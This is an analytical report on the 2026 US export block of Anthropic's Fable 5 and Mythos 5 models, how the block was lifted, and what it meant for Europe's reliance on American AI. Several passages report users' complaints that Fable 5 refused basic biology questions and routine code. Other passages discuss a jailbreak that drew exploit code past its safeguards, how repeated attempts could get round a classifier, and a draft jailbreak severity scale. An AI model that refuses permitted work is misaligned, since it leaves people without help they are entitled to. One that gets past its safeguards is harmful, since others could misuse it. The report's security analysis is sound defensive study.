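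Reports from Europe describe a change in attitude more than in purchasing. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty and is chief technology officer of the consultancy Accenture, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken an American cut-off seriously as a possibility until that weekend. He said there was no ready alternative, and that for most executives he speaks to, cost and performance still outweigh sovereignty. Arno Schäfer, chief executive of the Finnish cloud company UpCloud, said the conversation with decision-makers had changed. He stands to gain if they leave American suppliers, and he gave no figures for new customers.

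The available survey, by the cloud company CUDO Compute, found that 46% of British organisations felt geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, compared with 36% of organisations overall, while 43% put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty. Birchall presents these numbers as the state of opinion before the block, so they can't be used to measure its effect.

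After access returned, Fortune (2026) reported that customers wanted at least a fallback, especially in Europe, and that many more American companies were talking about open models. Neither Fortune nor the other coverage names a large business that left Anthropic for good because of the block. But a company can prepare a backup without leaving, for example by testing Kimi on its own server while it keeps paying Anthropic. Vercel restored Fable 5 on July 1, and Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, advised developers to set up automatic fallbacks to other models because the new safety classifiers might block routine coding requests. Those fallbacks would also give developers a second model if Fable 5 became unavailable again.

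## What Anthropic agreed to and how the block was lifted

Anthropic negotiated with the Commerce Department. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role that helped reduce friction. Officials said they would lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with their security concerns. Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps, with letters to Brown on June 26 and June 30.

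### The letter of June 26

Lutnick wrote on June 26 that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He named the partners in an annex, which does not appear to be public. Semafor reported that the annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026) added that they included many Fortune 500 firms. Other outlets described a narrower group. Sobhan mentioned only cybersecurity firms, and DeepLearning.AI's *Fable’s Return and Fallout* mentioned only government organisations. Semafor broke the story and quoted the letter at length, so its description is probably right.

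The administration didn't explain how it chose the organisations. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing in early June, so many of them were probably still waiting after the letter.

Even under the first letter, an American company didn't need a licence to use Mythos 5 inside the United States. The annex extended permission to listed companies' foreign employees and offices abroad. Lutnick's phrase "foreign national employees" seems to leave out contractors. If an Ohio power company listed in the annex paid an Indian firm to watch its network at night, that firm's analysts would apparently still have needed a licence.

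Anthropic's foreign employees also got an exemption, but only for Mythos 5. On a strict reading, a German researcher at Anthropic could now work with Mythos 5 but not with Fable 5, which runs on the same weights and has more safeguards. This was awkward because Anthropic was trying to repair Fable 5's safeguards.

Reddie (2026) pointed out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Lutnick's exemption expressly covered deemed exports. Lutnick would probably not have exempted foreign employees if he thought they could already use the model without a licence, so he evidently still read "export" broadly. He also kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios reported, so a listed hospital could have lost Mythos 5 again without doing anything wrong.

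### The letter of June 30

Four days later, BIS withdrew the June 12 controls entirely. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reproduces an X post in which Lutnick said that exports, reexports and transfers of "the Mythos or Fable models" no longer required a licence. He again mentioned deemed exports and cited the bureau's evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now" presented.

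Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw the letter, which records that Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to inform it of malicious activity. Spencer Fane noted that the specific terms remain undisclosed. This matters because Lutnick could reinstate the licence requirement if Anthropic broke a commitment. For example, if a user asks Fable 5 to write ransomware and the classifier blocks the request, the public wording doesn't settle whether Anthropic must report that user, or only one who gets an answer and then attacks someone.

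Lutnick's post covered both models and every kind of transfer named in the first letter, so no legal restriction remained. On July 17, S&P Global wrote that the agency had "partially reversed" the restriction, but did not say what remained. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department cleared both models at once. Anthropic later included the same dates in Claude's standing instructions. A passage from them, which Willison (2026) published in August, also states that the department lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

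S&P Global may have meant the June 26 letter, which really was a partial reversal, or Mythos 5 remaining closed to the public. But Anthropic had set that limit itself, before the block. The company's continuing talks with officials about Glasswing partners left the government some informal say, though no licence requirement enforced it.

### The new classifier

Anthropic's technical remedy was a new safety classifier trained to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. As before, Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead.

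The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would do against a variation designed to avoid it. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic looks for patterns of misuse, so the true risk is probably lower. Still, a classifier can't be expected to stop everything. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June by Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI.

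The remedy redirects users who try Amazon's technique to Opus 4.8, which could do the same work in Anthropic's tests, so it does little to stop people from getting the particular output in Amazon's report. It makes more sense if the aim is to keep people away from Fable 5's stronger abilities, since a search for ordinary flaws may be the first step towards something worse.

Anthropic warned that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This is hard to avoid because many vulnerabilities are bugs that an attacker can use. To illustrate with invented numbers, if programmers sent a million requests, 100 of them malicious, a classifier that caught 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Anthropic doesn't seem to have said how often fallbacks happened after the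 return.

After Fable 5 came back, Anthropic published a more detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should block:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as ransomware or sabotage of a water system. The classifiers should block all of these.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits or testing a client's defences by attacking them. Professionals do this work every day, but Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.
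- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging or fixing a known flaw. Any block here is probably a mistake.

By this list, the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report count as low-risk dual use if Anthropic is right that other models could find them, but the exploit code is closer to high-risk dual use.

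### Complaints after the return

Within days, some users reported that Fable 5 had got worse, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. They said it refused basic biology questions and was more restrictive about code. Others objected to the price. Anthropic had let subscribers on paid plans use the model for up to half of their weekly usage limit until July 7. After that, they would need to buy credits. Anthropic later extended the deadline to July 12.

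Only the complaints about code clearly match the change Anthropic made for the government. Fable 5 had biology safeguards from the start, and the usage limits were a commercial decision. In a more relevant case, Resilient Cyber's author asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks and the system switched him to Opus 4.8, though the original classifiers might have done the same.

Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards in an update. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), dated August 7, reported that the update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Users would see far fewer when they asked about symptoms or lab results, for example. Anthropic had also promised on June 30 to refine the cyber classifiers over the following weeks, but no comparable figure is known for them. It later released Claude Opus 5, which is cheaper to run than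 Fable 5 and better at many tasks. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, judged that the new model addressed some of the complaints about Fable but not all.

### The commitments to the government

On June 30, Anthropic published its own list of four commitments, which was longer than the list in Lutnick's letter. It described them as a mix of existing work and new proposals but did not label each one. The table separates the two as far as Anthropic's wording allows.

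| Commitment | Already in place | Apparently new |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Nearly two years of joint work on testing models before deployment | Expanded early access to models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff assigned to help the testers |
| Sharing information about safeguards | Threat reports that Anthropic published | Prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, new safeguards for the government to test, threat reports before publication, and a part in a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities |
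| Joint research | Some collaboration on testing | Dedicated teams and a "significant" allocation of computing power |
| A common industry standard | Talks with officials on the June 2 executive order | Evaluations and tools that the government can use with every developer |

The promise to share information is the newest. The clearinghouse comes from the June 2 executive order, so Anthropic can't have belonged to it for long. The promise also addresses what went wrong in June, when officials heard about the bypass from Amazon rather than Anthropic. But Anthropic promised to report only "significant" jailbreaks and considered Amazon's a minor one, so it might have kept the promise without reporting that bypass.

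The promise of early access mostly expands existing practice. Government testers had already worked on Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and the executive order provides for up to 30 days of access before a release. Anthropic didn't say how many days of access it would give, or how much computing power it would commit to the joint research. The fourth commitment is barely a concession, because a standard that applied to every developer would protect Anthropic from being singled out again.

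Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a site where security researchers report flaws, for people who find cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. It also published the draft severity scale it had promised. At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, praised the company's cooperation. Anthropic also promised early testing and threat reports, but these happen in private, so the best available evidence that it kept those promises is indirect. Lutnick is not known to have reimposed the licence requirement, even after Anthropic released newer versions of both models.

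The commitments were only partly voluntary. Kessler, the head of BIS, told the same hearing that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process in the executive order.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was, so Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10.

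The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for a finding that is merely informational, to CJS-4, for a critical one. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score, 4, is for output at an expert's level, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
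- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero.

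The sum gives a provisional level, which an assessor can raise but not lower. An assessor can raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

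The table below applies the draft rules to the published facts about Amazon's finding. The scores are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic, Amazon or the government.

| Axis | Published facts | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested reproduced the exploit | Zero |
| Breadth | The technique worked on several flaws but produced exploit code for only one | Low to middling |
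| Ease of weaponisation | Anthropic itself argued that the technique was simple | Fairly high |
| Discoverability | Amazon reported it privately, but its researchers had needed at most two days to find it | Low on June 12, higher once descriptions of it appeared |

The result is CJS-0, regardless of the scores in the last three rows. Those scores would count if the capability gain were even slightly above zero. An official who distrusted Anthropic's comparison tests could give the finding one point on the first axis, and the total would then be noticeably higher because the technique was so easy to use.

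The June 12 dispute is therefore almost entirely about the first axis, which Anthropic wrote to fit its own side of the argument. The draft has no axis for the officials' worry that a small hole in Fable 5's safeguards meant a larger one was likely, although an assessor can raise a jailbreak's level if combining it with other known jailbreaks produces something worse. Anthropic also promised to begin deploying immediate countermeasures only for the most severe class of jailbreak. Under its own scale, it could have given the government much the same answer it gave on June 12.

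Measuring against existing tools makes sense because blocking something that any attacker can already get elsewhere protects nobody. But the comparison changes whenever a developer releases a stronger model. If two companies each release a model that can find the same difficult flaws, a jailbreak of either model scores lower than it would if only one such model existed, even though the flaws are just as dangerous.

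Resilient Cyber raised a different objection, based on the history of CVSS. For years, security teams used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although a score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine matters. US federal agencies have since moved to a method that considers these factors. Jailbreaking a shop's customer-service chatbot is very different from using the same jailbreak on an agent that controls a company's servers, but Anthropic's four axes don't account for what the model is connected to. Resilient Cyber also doubted that AI companies should own the scale that rates their products, and preferred a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. Its author isn't neutral, since he is a founding member of OWASP's own scoring project for AI, but the same doubt would apply to software vendors who graded their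 own flaws.

Anthropic called the scale an early draft and asked for criticism. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published a later version, and the government doesn't appear to have adopted the scale.

### A repair or a settlement

Lutnick presented the outcome as a security problem that the two sides had solved. He wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". A US official's account supports this. According to the official, government testers rejected Anthropic's first changes to the safeguards, which officials could have accepted if they had only wanted to end the block without embarrassment.

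The new classifier addressed only a small part of what officials had said they feared. It targeted Amazon's technique, but the UK's AI Security Institute had also reported progress towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had yet found one and that experts were still looking. The classifier also didn't address the legal ground for the order, which was the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. Anthropic announced no nationality checks when Fable 5 returned, so an intelligence officer using a false name could open an account as easily as before the block, although the model would be somewhat harder to misuse.

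Both sides also had other reasons to settle. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) noted that investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May and that it had filed to sell shares to the public. The possibility that the government might switch off Anthropic's products at any time was a serious risk to that sale. The administration faced frustrated allies and an open letter from security specialists. Spencer Fane thought that Lutnick's decision to write to Brown instead of Amodei reinforced the impression that the two sides had negotiated around a personal quarrel. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile".

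A modest repair and some fairly undemanding promises probably gave both sides an acceptable reason to end a block that was hurting them, though "face-saving" goes too far if it means that the repair was only for show. The treatment of Mythos 5 supports this explanation. Anthropic still needed a licence to give that model to any foreign organisation until June 30, when Lutnick dropped the requirement for both models. The new classifier can't be why he dropped it for Mythos 5, because Anthropic built the classifier for Fable 5.

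## What the block showed about Europe's dependence on American AI

Lutnick and Anthropic settled the block between themselves. European governments could ask for access but had no say in the decision, and many European politicians concluded that Europe needed its own AI models. The block is a good reason for Europe to have a capable model that no foreign government can withdraw, but a weaker reason to try to match Mythos.

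### How governments responded

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, responded on Sunday, June 14. Foo and Bayer report in *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* that its spokesperson Thomas Regnier agreed the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but said that measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners". Regnier objected to treating allies differently from Americans, but didn't deny that Washington could restrict a dangerous model. The terms of Lutnick's letter did treat allies differently, but the shutdown at first affected everyone, including Americans. Bertuzzi wrote in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* that Anthropic had cut off all non-US users, which made the shutdown sound more discriminatory than it was.

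A day later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, wrote that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". AFP's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reported that she also urged the EU to quickly adopt a package of laws meant to reduce its dependence on American and Asian technology. The Commission had proposed the package on June 3, nine days before the block.

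French politicians were blunter. Bruno Retailleau, a former interior minister who is running for president in 2027, warned that a country dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Jordan Bardella, president of the far-right National Rally, wanted more support for Mistral, France's leading AI company. Rennolds collected these reactions in *'Wake-up call'*, along with one from the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders, who mainly wanted access to Fable 5 restored. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Christakis adds the left-winger Jean-Luc Mélenchon, who spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S.", and the centrist Gabriel Attal, who declared that the AI wars had begun. Several of the French politicians may run for president and so had some reason to be dramatic, but they rarely agree on anything else.

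Former British security minister Tom Tugendhat blamed Britain's weakness in AI on high energy costs and too much emphasis on safety. Key (2026) warned in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that British companies that build on American models would always be a step behind if such blocks became frequent. Canada's reaction is less well documented, though Tom's Hardware mentions prominent Canadians among those who wanted more control over access to frontier models.

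The G7 leaders met at Evian, in France, from June 15 to 17. At the opening dinner, officials discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, mainly with Lutnick, that would give approved countries or companies access to the most advanced American models, according to Michael West Media's *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI*. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that French President Emmanuel Macron had also discussed options with Amodei. Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment. He expected progress within weeks, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). In their joint statement, however, the leaders only asked officials to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

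Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to Virkkunen in late June suggesting that the EU explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He proposed offering the company legal certainty, market access and capital. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) noted that he didn't specify whether he meant a subsidiary, an arrangement for storing data in Europe, or a share in the company, and that he expected people to doubt the idea was feasible. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* described it as a plan to move Anthropic's headquarters, but Pröll's published words are vaguer. Virkkunen's office had not replied publicly by June 29.

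### What technological sovereignty requires

Some of these politicians used "sovereignty" to mean owning the technology. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy proposed a less demanding definition, under which sovereignty means being able to use critical technology even during a geopolitical conflict and doesn't require self-sufficiency. By this definition, a country can import a model and still be sovereign, provided no foreign government can cut off its access in a crisis.

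Take a hospital in Lyon that uses an AI model to check its software for flaws. Whether it could keep doing so after an order like Lutnick's depends on four things:

- Where the servers stand. French authorities can protect a machine in Lyon, but not one in Virginia.
- Whose law binds the provider. An American company has to obey an American order wherever its servers are.
- Who holds the weights. If the hospital has its own copy, it doesn't need the provider to keep the service running.
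- Whether a substitute exists. If another model does the job nearly as well, losing the first is a nuisance rather than an emergency.

The remedies that Europeans proposed change different items on this list.

| Remedy | Where the servers stand | Whose law binds the provider | Who holds the weights | Whether it adds a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running Claude in European data centres | Europe | American | Anthropic | No |
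| An Anthropic subsidiary in Europe | Probably Europe | European and, for the models, American | Anthropic | No |
| Mistral's models | Europe, if there is enough capacity | European | Mistral | Yes, but a weaker one |
| A downloaded open model | Wherever the user chooses | No provider is necessary | The user | Yes, until it is out of date |
| A guarantee of access to Claude | No change | American, with a promise attached | Anthropic | No |

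#### European data centres

Moving Claude to servers in Europe would not have protected it from the block in June. Lutnick's order applied to Anthropic and its models regardless of where they were hosted, and sending the weights to Europe counts as an export under US rules. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, reached much the same conclusion in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It thought that hosting computing on French soil might help in negotiations with Washington but would not prevent Washington from cutting off American services.

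Europe does need data centres to run other models. The United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to the research group Epoch AI (cited in Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). A European company with an excellent model might therefore struggle to find machines to run it. The council also warned that new French data centres will do little for sovereignty if American technology companies take most of the capacity.

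#### Anthropic in Europe

The simpler versions of Pröll's idea fail under US export law. A subsidiary incorporated in Vienna would count as a foreign person, so on June 12 Anthropic would have needed a licence to share Fable 5 with it. A European stake in Anthropic would bring some shareholder votes but no exemption from that law. To move the whole company, Anthropic would have to take the weights out of the United States, and Washington could refuse permission.

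The Decoder also doubted that Anthropic would want to move to Europe, given the company's patriotism and the Trump administration's readiness to retaliate. But it pointed out that American AI companies count on European revenue to pay for training and data centres. This gives Europe some bargaining power, which it could more easily use to ask for reliable access than to get a company to move.

#### Mistral and other European developers

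Most of the French politicians had Mistral in mind as the remedy. A French company that runs its own model on servers in France doesn't need Lutnick's permission to serve a hospital in Lyon. But Mistral's models lag in quality. Jonas Geiping, a researcher at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, said the company had "fallen far behind" over the past two years. In June it was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion, about a fortieth of Anthropic's valuation at the time.

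Mistral would not be fully independent either, because European developers rely heavily on American chips. A US ban on selling new chips to Europe could make future models much harder to train, though existing models would keep running on chips already installed there. Matthias Hein, of the University of Tübingen, argued that Europe needs several AI providers of its own.

#### Open models

An open model is the only remedy on the list that gives users the weights. Once the Lyon hospital has downloaded Kimi K2.7, neither Washington nor Beijing can withdraw that copy. Many of the best open models are Chinese. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) described Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi as comparable in performance to American models and much cheaper to run. Their performance is comparable on many everyday tasks, but less so on the difficult cybersecurity tasks for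 which defenders wanted Mythos.

The Decoder objected that Europe would exchange dependence on Washington for dependence on Beijing, since Chinese developers could change their licences or keep their best models to themselves. This is a real risk for future models, but it would take effect much more slowly than a cut-off. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights tomorrow, the hospital could keep using Kimi for years while it looked for a replacement, whereas Fable 5's customers had a few hours at most in June. Hein also warned that nobody should count on commercial companies to continue giving away their weights, which applies to American and European developers as well.

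#### Guarantees

Paul Röttger, of the Oxford Internet Institute, thought Europe should secure access by contract because it could not build models to compete with Mythos or Fable 5. He said Europe should tie access to investment in data centres and back this with credible trade threats. A contract with Anthropic alone could not override an order from Washington, so Europe would also need a promise from the US government, which the government could still break.

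In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for chips and AI. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the declaration, and his main request was guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models. According to Reiners, he came back without even an informal promise. France had at least received informal assurances that members would not have to copy US export controls on chips.

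Washington might be more willing to make a smaller promise, such as giving allied governments thirty days' notice before restricting a model, except in an emergency. Most companies could then test a replacement in time. But officials considered the situation in June an emergency, so the promise might not have applied.

### Whether Europe must build its own models

The argument for building European models usually goes like this:

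1. Washington can cut off a leading American model overnight.
2. Europe relies on such models.
3. Europe must therefore build its own.

The first premise is true in practice. Lutnick may have lacked the legal power to stop Anthropic from serving a developer in Paris, but the developer lost access to Fable 5 anyway. Similar cases had occurred before. The French council recalled that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an order by Trump, and that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court under US sanctions, can no longer use American digital services. Those measures targeted one country and one person, whereas the June order covered foreigners everywhere. Still, the council thought Washington was unlikely to cut off ordinary services, such as office software and cloud hosting, on a large scale or for long.

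The second premise is harder to establish. Virkkunen's supporters often cite the EU's estimate that companies outside the bloc provide over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. That figure covers far more than AI and doesn't measure how many Europeans would struggle without a particular model. Few could have struggled without Fable 5 on June 12, because it was three days old and Opus 4.8 still worked.

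Europe's reliance on American AI is likely to grow, though. European companies and public bodies are preparing to use AI on a large scale, and Geiping warned that a cut-off could seriously damage the economy once important processes depend on strong AI. Europe already lacks a good substitute for the most capable models in cyber defence and perhaps in military technology. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Nolan that the best models now go into drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity.

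Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if Europe can also build such models and nothing cheaper would protect it well enough. European researchers disagree about both points. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants an "Airbus moment", in which countries would invest jointly in models, chips and efficient computing, as they once did in aircraft. The European AI Forum's *NO SURPRISE, NO WAKE-UP CALL* demanded an immediate summit on AI sovereignty and complained that Europe was building neither models nor infrastructure fast enough. Geiping said that large data centres and enough electricity are missing, and that power generation in Germany has fallen to its 1985 level. Retailleau pointed to France's nuclear power, which may well help with the electricity but doesn't help Mistral catch up.

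Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubted that closing the gap with American models was worth the cost if European models trailed by only a few percentage points. She suggested building smaller models that need less electricity. Her argument is strong for a ministry that wants to summarise documents, but weaker for a bank whose attackers have a better model, because the attackers need to find only one flaw that the bank's model missed.

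Cooperation with other countries would make a large model more affordable. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested pooling computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Euronews (2026) discussed a similar coalition that included Japan and described it as a sort of insurance. As insurance, a European model that can run hospitals and ministries adequately during a cut-off would provide most of the protection at a fraction of the cost of matching Anthropic. The main exception is cyber defence, where Europe would still want access to the best models.

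The June 3 package doesn't clearly aim at either goal. The Commission wants to triple data centre capacity within five to seven years. It estimates total investment of €422 billion over a decade, from chips to open-source software, but has not settled where the money will come from. Under its proposed rules, only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard, and any supplier could compete for the rest. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who founded an industry campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble". The French council also complained that governments were doing much more to increase the supply of European technology than to make sure anyone bought it.

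The council also hoped the block would help European companies recruit some of the many foreign developers at American companies, because the restrictions affected them directly. But it admitted that France offers little work at the frontier of AI apart from Mistral, AMI Labs and a few others.

### Whether the block was aimed at Europe

Many Europeans called the order a "kill switch", meaning a way to shut off a service remotely and instantly. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, thought the order disproved the claim that Washington would never disrupt digital services to Europe.

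Christakis gave the fullest reply, arguing that officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, Americans included, and that the shutdown gave them what they wanted. He said they wrote the order in terms of foreign persons because export controls work that way, and no other law would have let them act as quickly. In the 1990s the United States had likewise restricted exports of strong encryption while Americans remained free to use it at home. Reiners agreed that the administration had used the only tool available. He added that a government that wanted to coerce its allies had less self-destructive options than making one of its most successful companies turn off its products.

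The French council instead thought that the order deliberately targeted foreigners as an extension of US efforts to contain China, and that one purpose was to prevent Chinese developers from distilling the models. Officials gave other reasons for the order, so it isn't clear that preventing distillation was a purpose. There is much more evidence that Europeans were bystanders. Fortune (2026) called them "collateral damage" in a dispute between the administration and Anthropic.

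Europe's dependence on American AI is a problem even if the block was not hostile to Europe. A factory that loses power because of a dispute between its electricity supplier and a regulator still cannot run. An unintended cut-off may even be harder to guard against, since Europe cannot prevent it by staying on good terms with Washington.

The block probably did little damage because it was short, but the next one could last longer. Lutnick's first letter set no end date, so on June 13 a European company could not know whether to wait a week or rewrite its software. The block ended quickly partly because Anthropic could repair the flaw at issue. An order issued over a trade dispute, for instance, might last until Europe made a concession.

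Christakis himself made the best counter-argument, that the order sorted people by nationality rather than by threat. It covered a French engineer defending a power grid but not an American cybercriminal in Ohio. He quoted a former US official who found it "absurd" that Washington allowed exports of advanced chips to China while stopping Canadians inside the United States from using a leading model. Christakis blamed this on the legal tool. That explains why Lutnick drafted the first letter as he did, but officials chose the tool and could have exempted allied governments in the same letter.

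As Christakis stressed, Americans and Europeans lost access to the models equally. That changed when Lutnick's second letter let approved American institutions use Mythos 5 again but gave no comparable permission to any European organisation, including those Anthropic had already vetted. Regnier's complaint about discrimination was therefore true in practice, as well as on paper, for the last four days of the block.

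Christakis also noted the irony that European governments have long argued that authorities should be able to restrict an unsafe AI model, and would have felt pressure to act on a similar warning. He said this doesn't excuse the secrecy or the failure to notify allies. He also rejected the idea that Europe is better off without such models, because its banks and hospitals need them to find flaws before attackers do.

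### From July to December

The EU's main response after the block was to seek access to American models. On July 7 the Commission presented an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. In the text on the Council of the EU's website, the Commission acknowledges that frontier cyber capabilities come mainly from outside the Union. In the European Commission (2026) press release, Virkkunen spoke of focusing "existing capabilities, networks and the legal framework". Lucilla Sioli, director of the EU's AI Office, said the plan included a blueprint for organising access to models and choosing trusted users.

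Sioli was speaking at a European Parliament hearing on July 14, described in White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. The committee had asked for Anthropic's head of public policy, but the company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, which annoyed some members. Dirk Gotink, a Dutch member, said the block showed that the partnership with the United States was less solid than Europeans had expected. Greenberg replied that Anthropic would work with the US government on a framework that gave customers and other governments more predictability. Anthropic probably couldn't have promised much more, since it had just switched off its own products on the US government's orders.

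On August 2, the EU AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models became enforceable, and the Commission said it would seek access to models if necessary. This gives Europe some power over companies that want to sell there, but it would not have kept Fable 5 running in June. If the Commission demanded access that the US government had forbidden, Anthropic would have to break one law or the other, and it might leave the European market instead.

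#### ENISA's access to Mythos 5

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is the clearest example of a European body waiting for an American model. Anthropic offered it a place in Project Glasswing at the end of May, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). But Agence Europe reported that the two sides still had to agree on terms for secure access, and an ENISA source said nothing was confirmed. On July 1, the Commission acknowledged that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). SoftwareSeni's claim that ENISA lost the model on June 12 after using it for 11 days therefore appears to be wrong.

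ENISA received Mythos 5 in September. The Commission announced the access on September 10, 101 days after Bloomberg's report (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). The licence requirement was in force for 18 of those days, and 72 came after Lutnick lifted it on June 30. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes the delay to the export controls and to months of argument over the nature and scope of the access. The dates suggest that the argument contributed more to the delay than the controls did, although Anthropic was still discussing foreign Glasswing partners with the US government after the requirement was lifted.

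OpenAI gave ENISA access much faster, within about a week of releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The agency had already received an earlier OpenAI model for cybersecurity. Having two suppliers gives ENISA some protection if one is slow or difficult, but none against a US government block, because both are American.

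ENISA can use Mythos 5 only for defence, and in September it did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. A source told Techzine that Britain's AI Security Institute did not have it either. The Next Web pointed out that nobody had said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA was testing, and a version with more safeguards may give different results.

#### The autumn

By October, the US and Europe were still far from agreeing on guarantees of access. In a blog post, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, dismissed European technological sovereignty as backward and counterproductive. Reiners complained that Helberg had not addressed why Europeans wanted it. Reiners urged Washington to promise access in its own interest, because every customer it scares off weakens its plan for allies to rely on American AI instead of China's. He also wrote that US controls on frontier models had only tightened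 since the G7 summit, which is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's withdrawal of the June order two weeks later.

The EU and Canada were preparing a partnership that Reiners saw as a way to gain bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI. Meanwhile, French and German leaders wanted a new trade tool that could close whole European markets to Chinese goods. That aim is in some tension with using Chinese open models as a backup, although downloaded models are much harder to stop at a border than physical goods such as cars.

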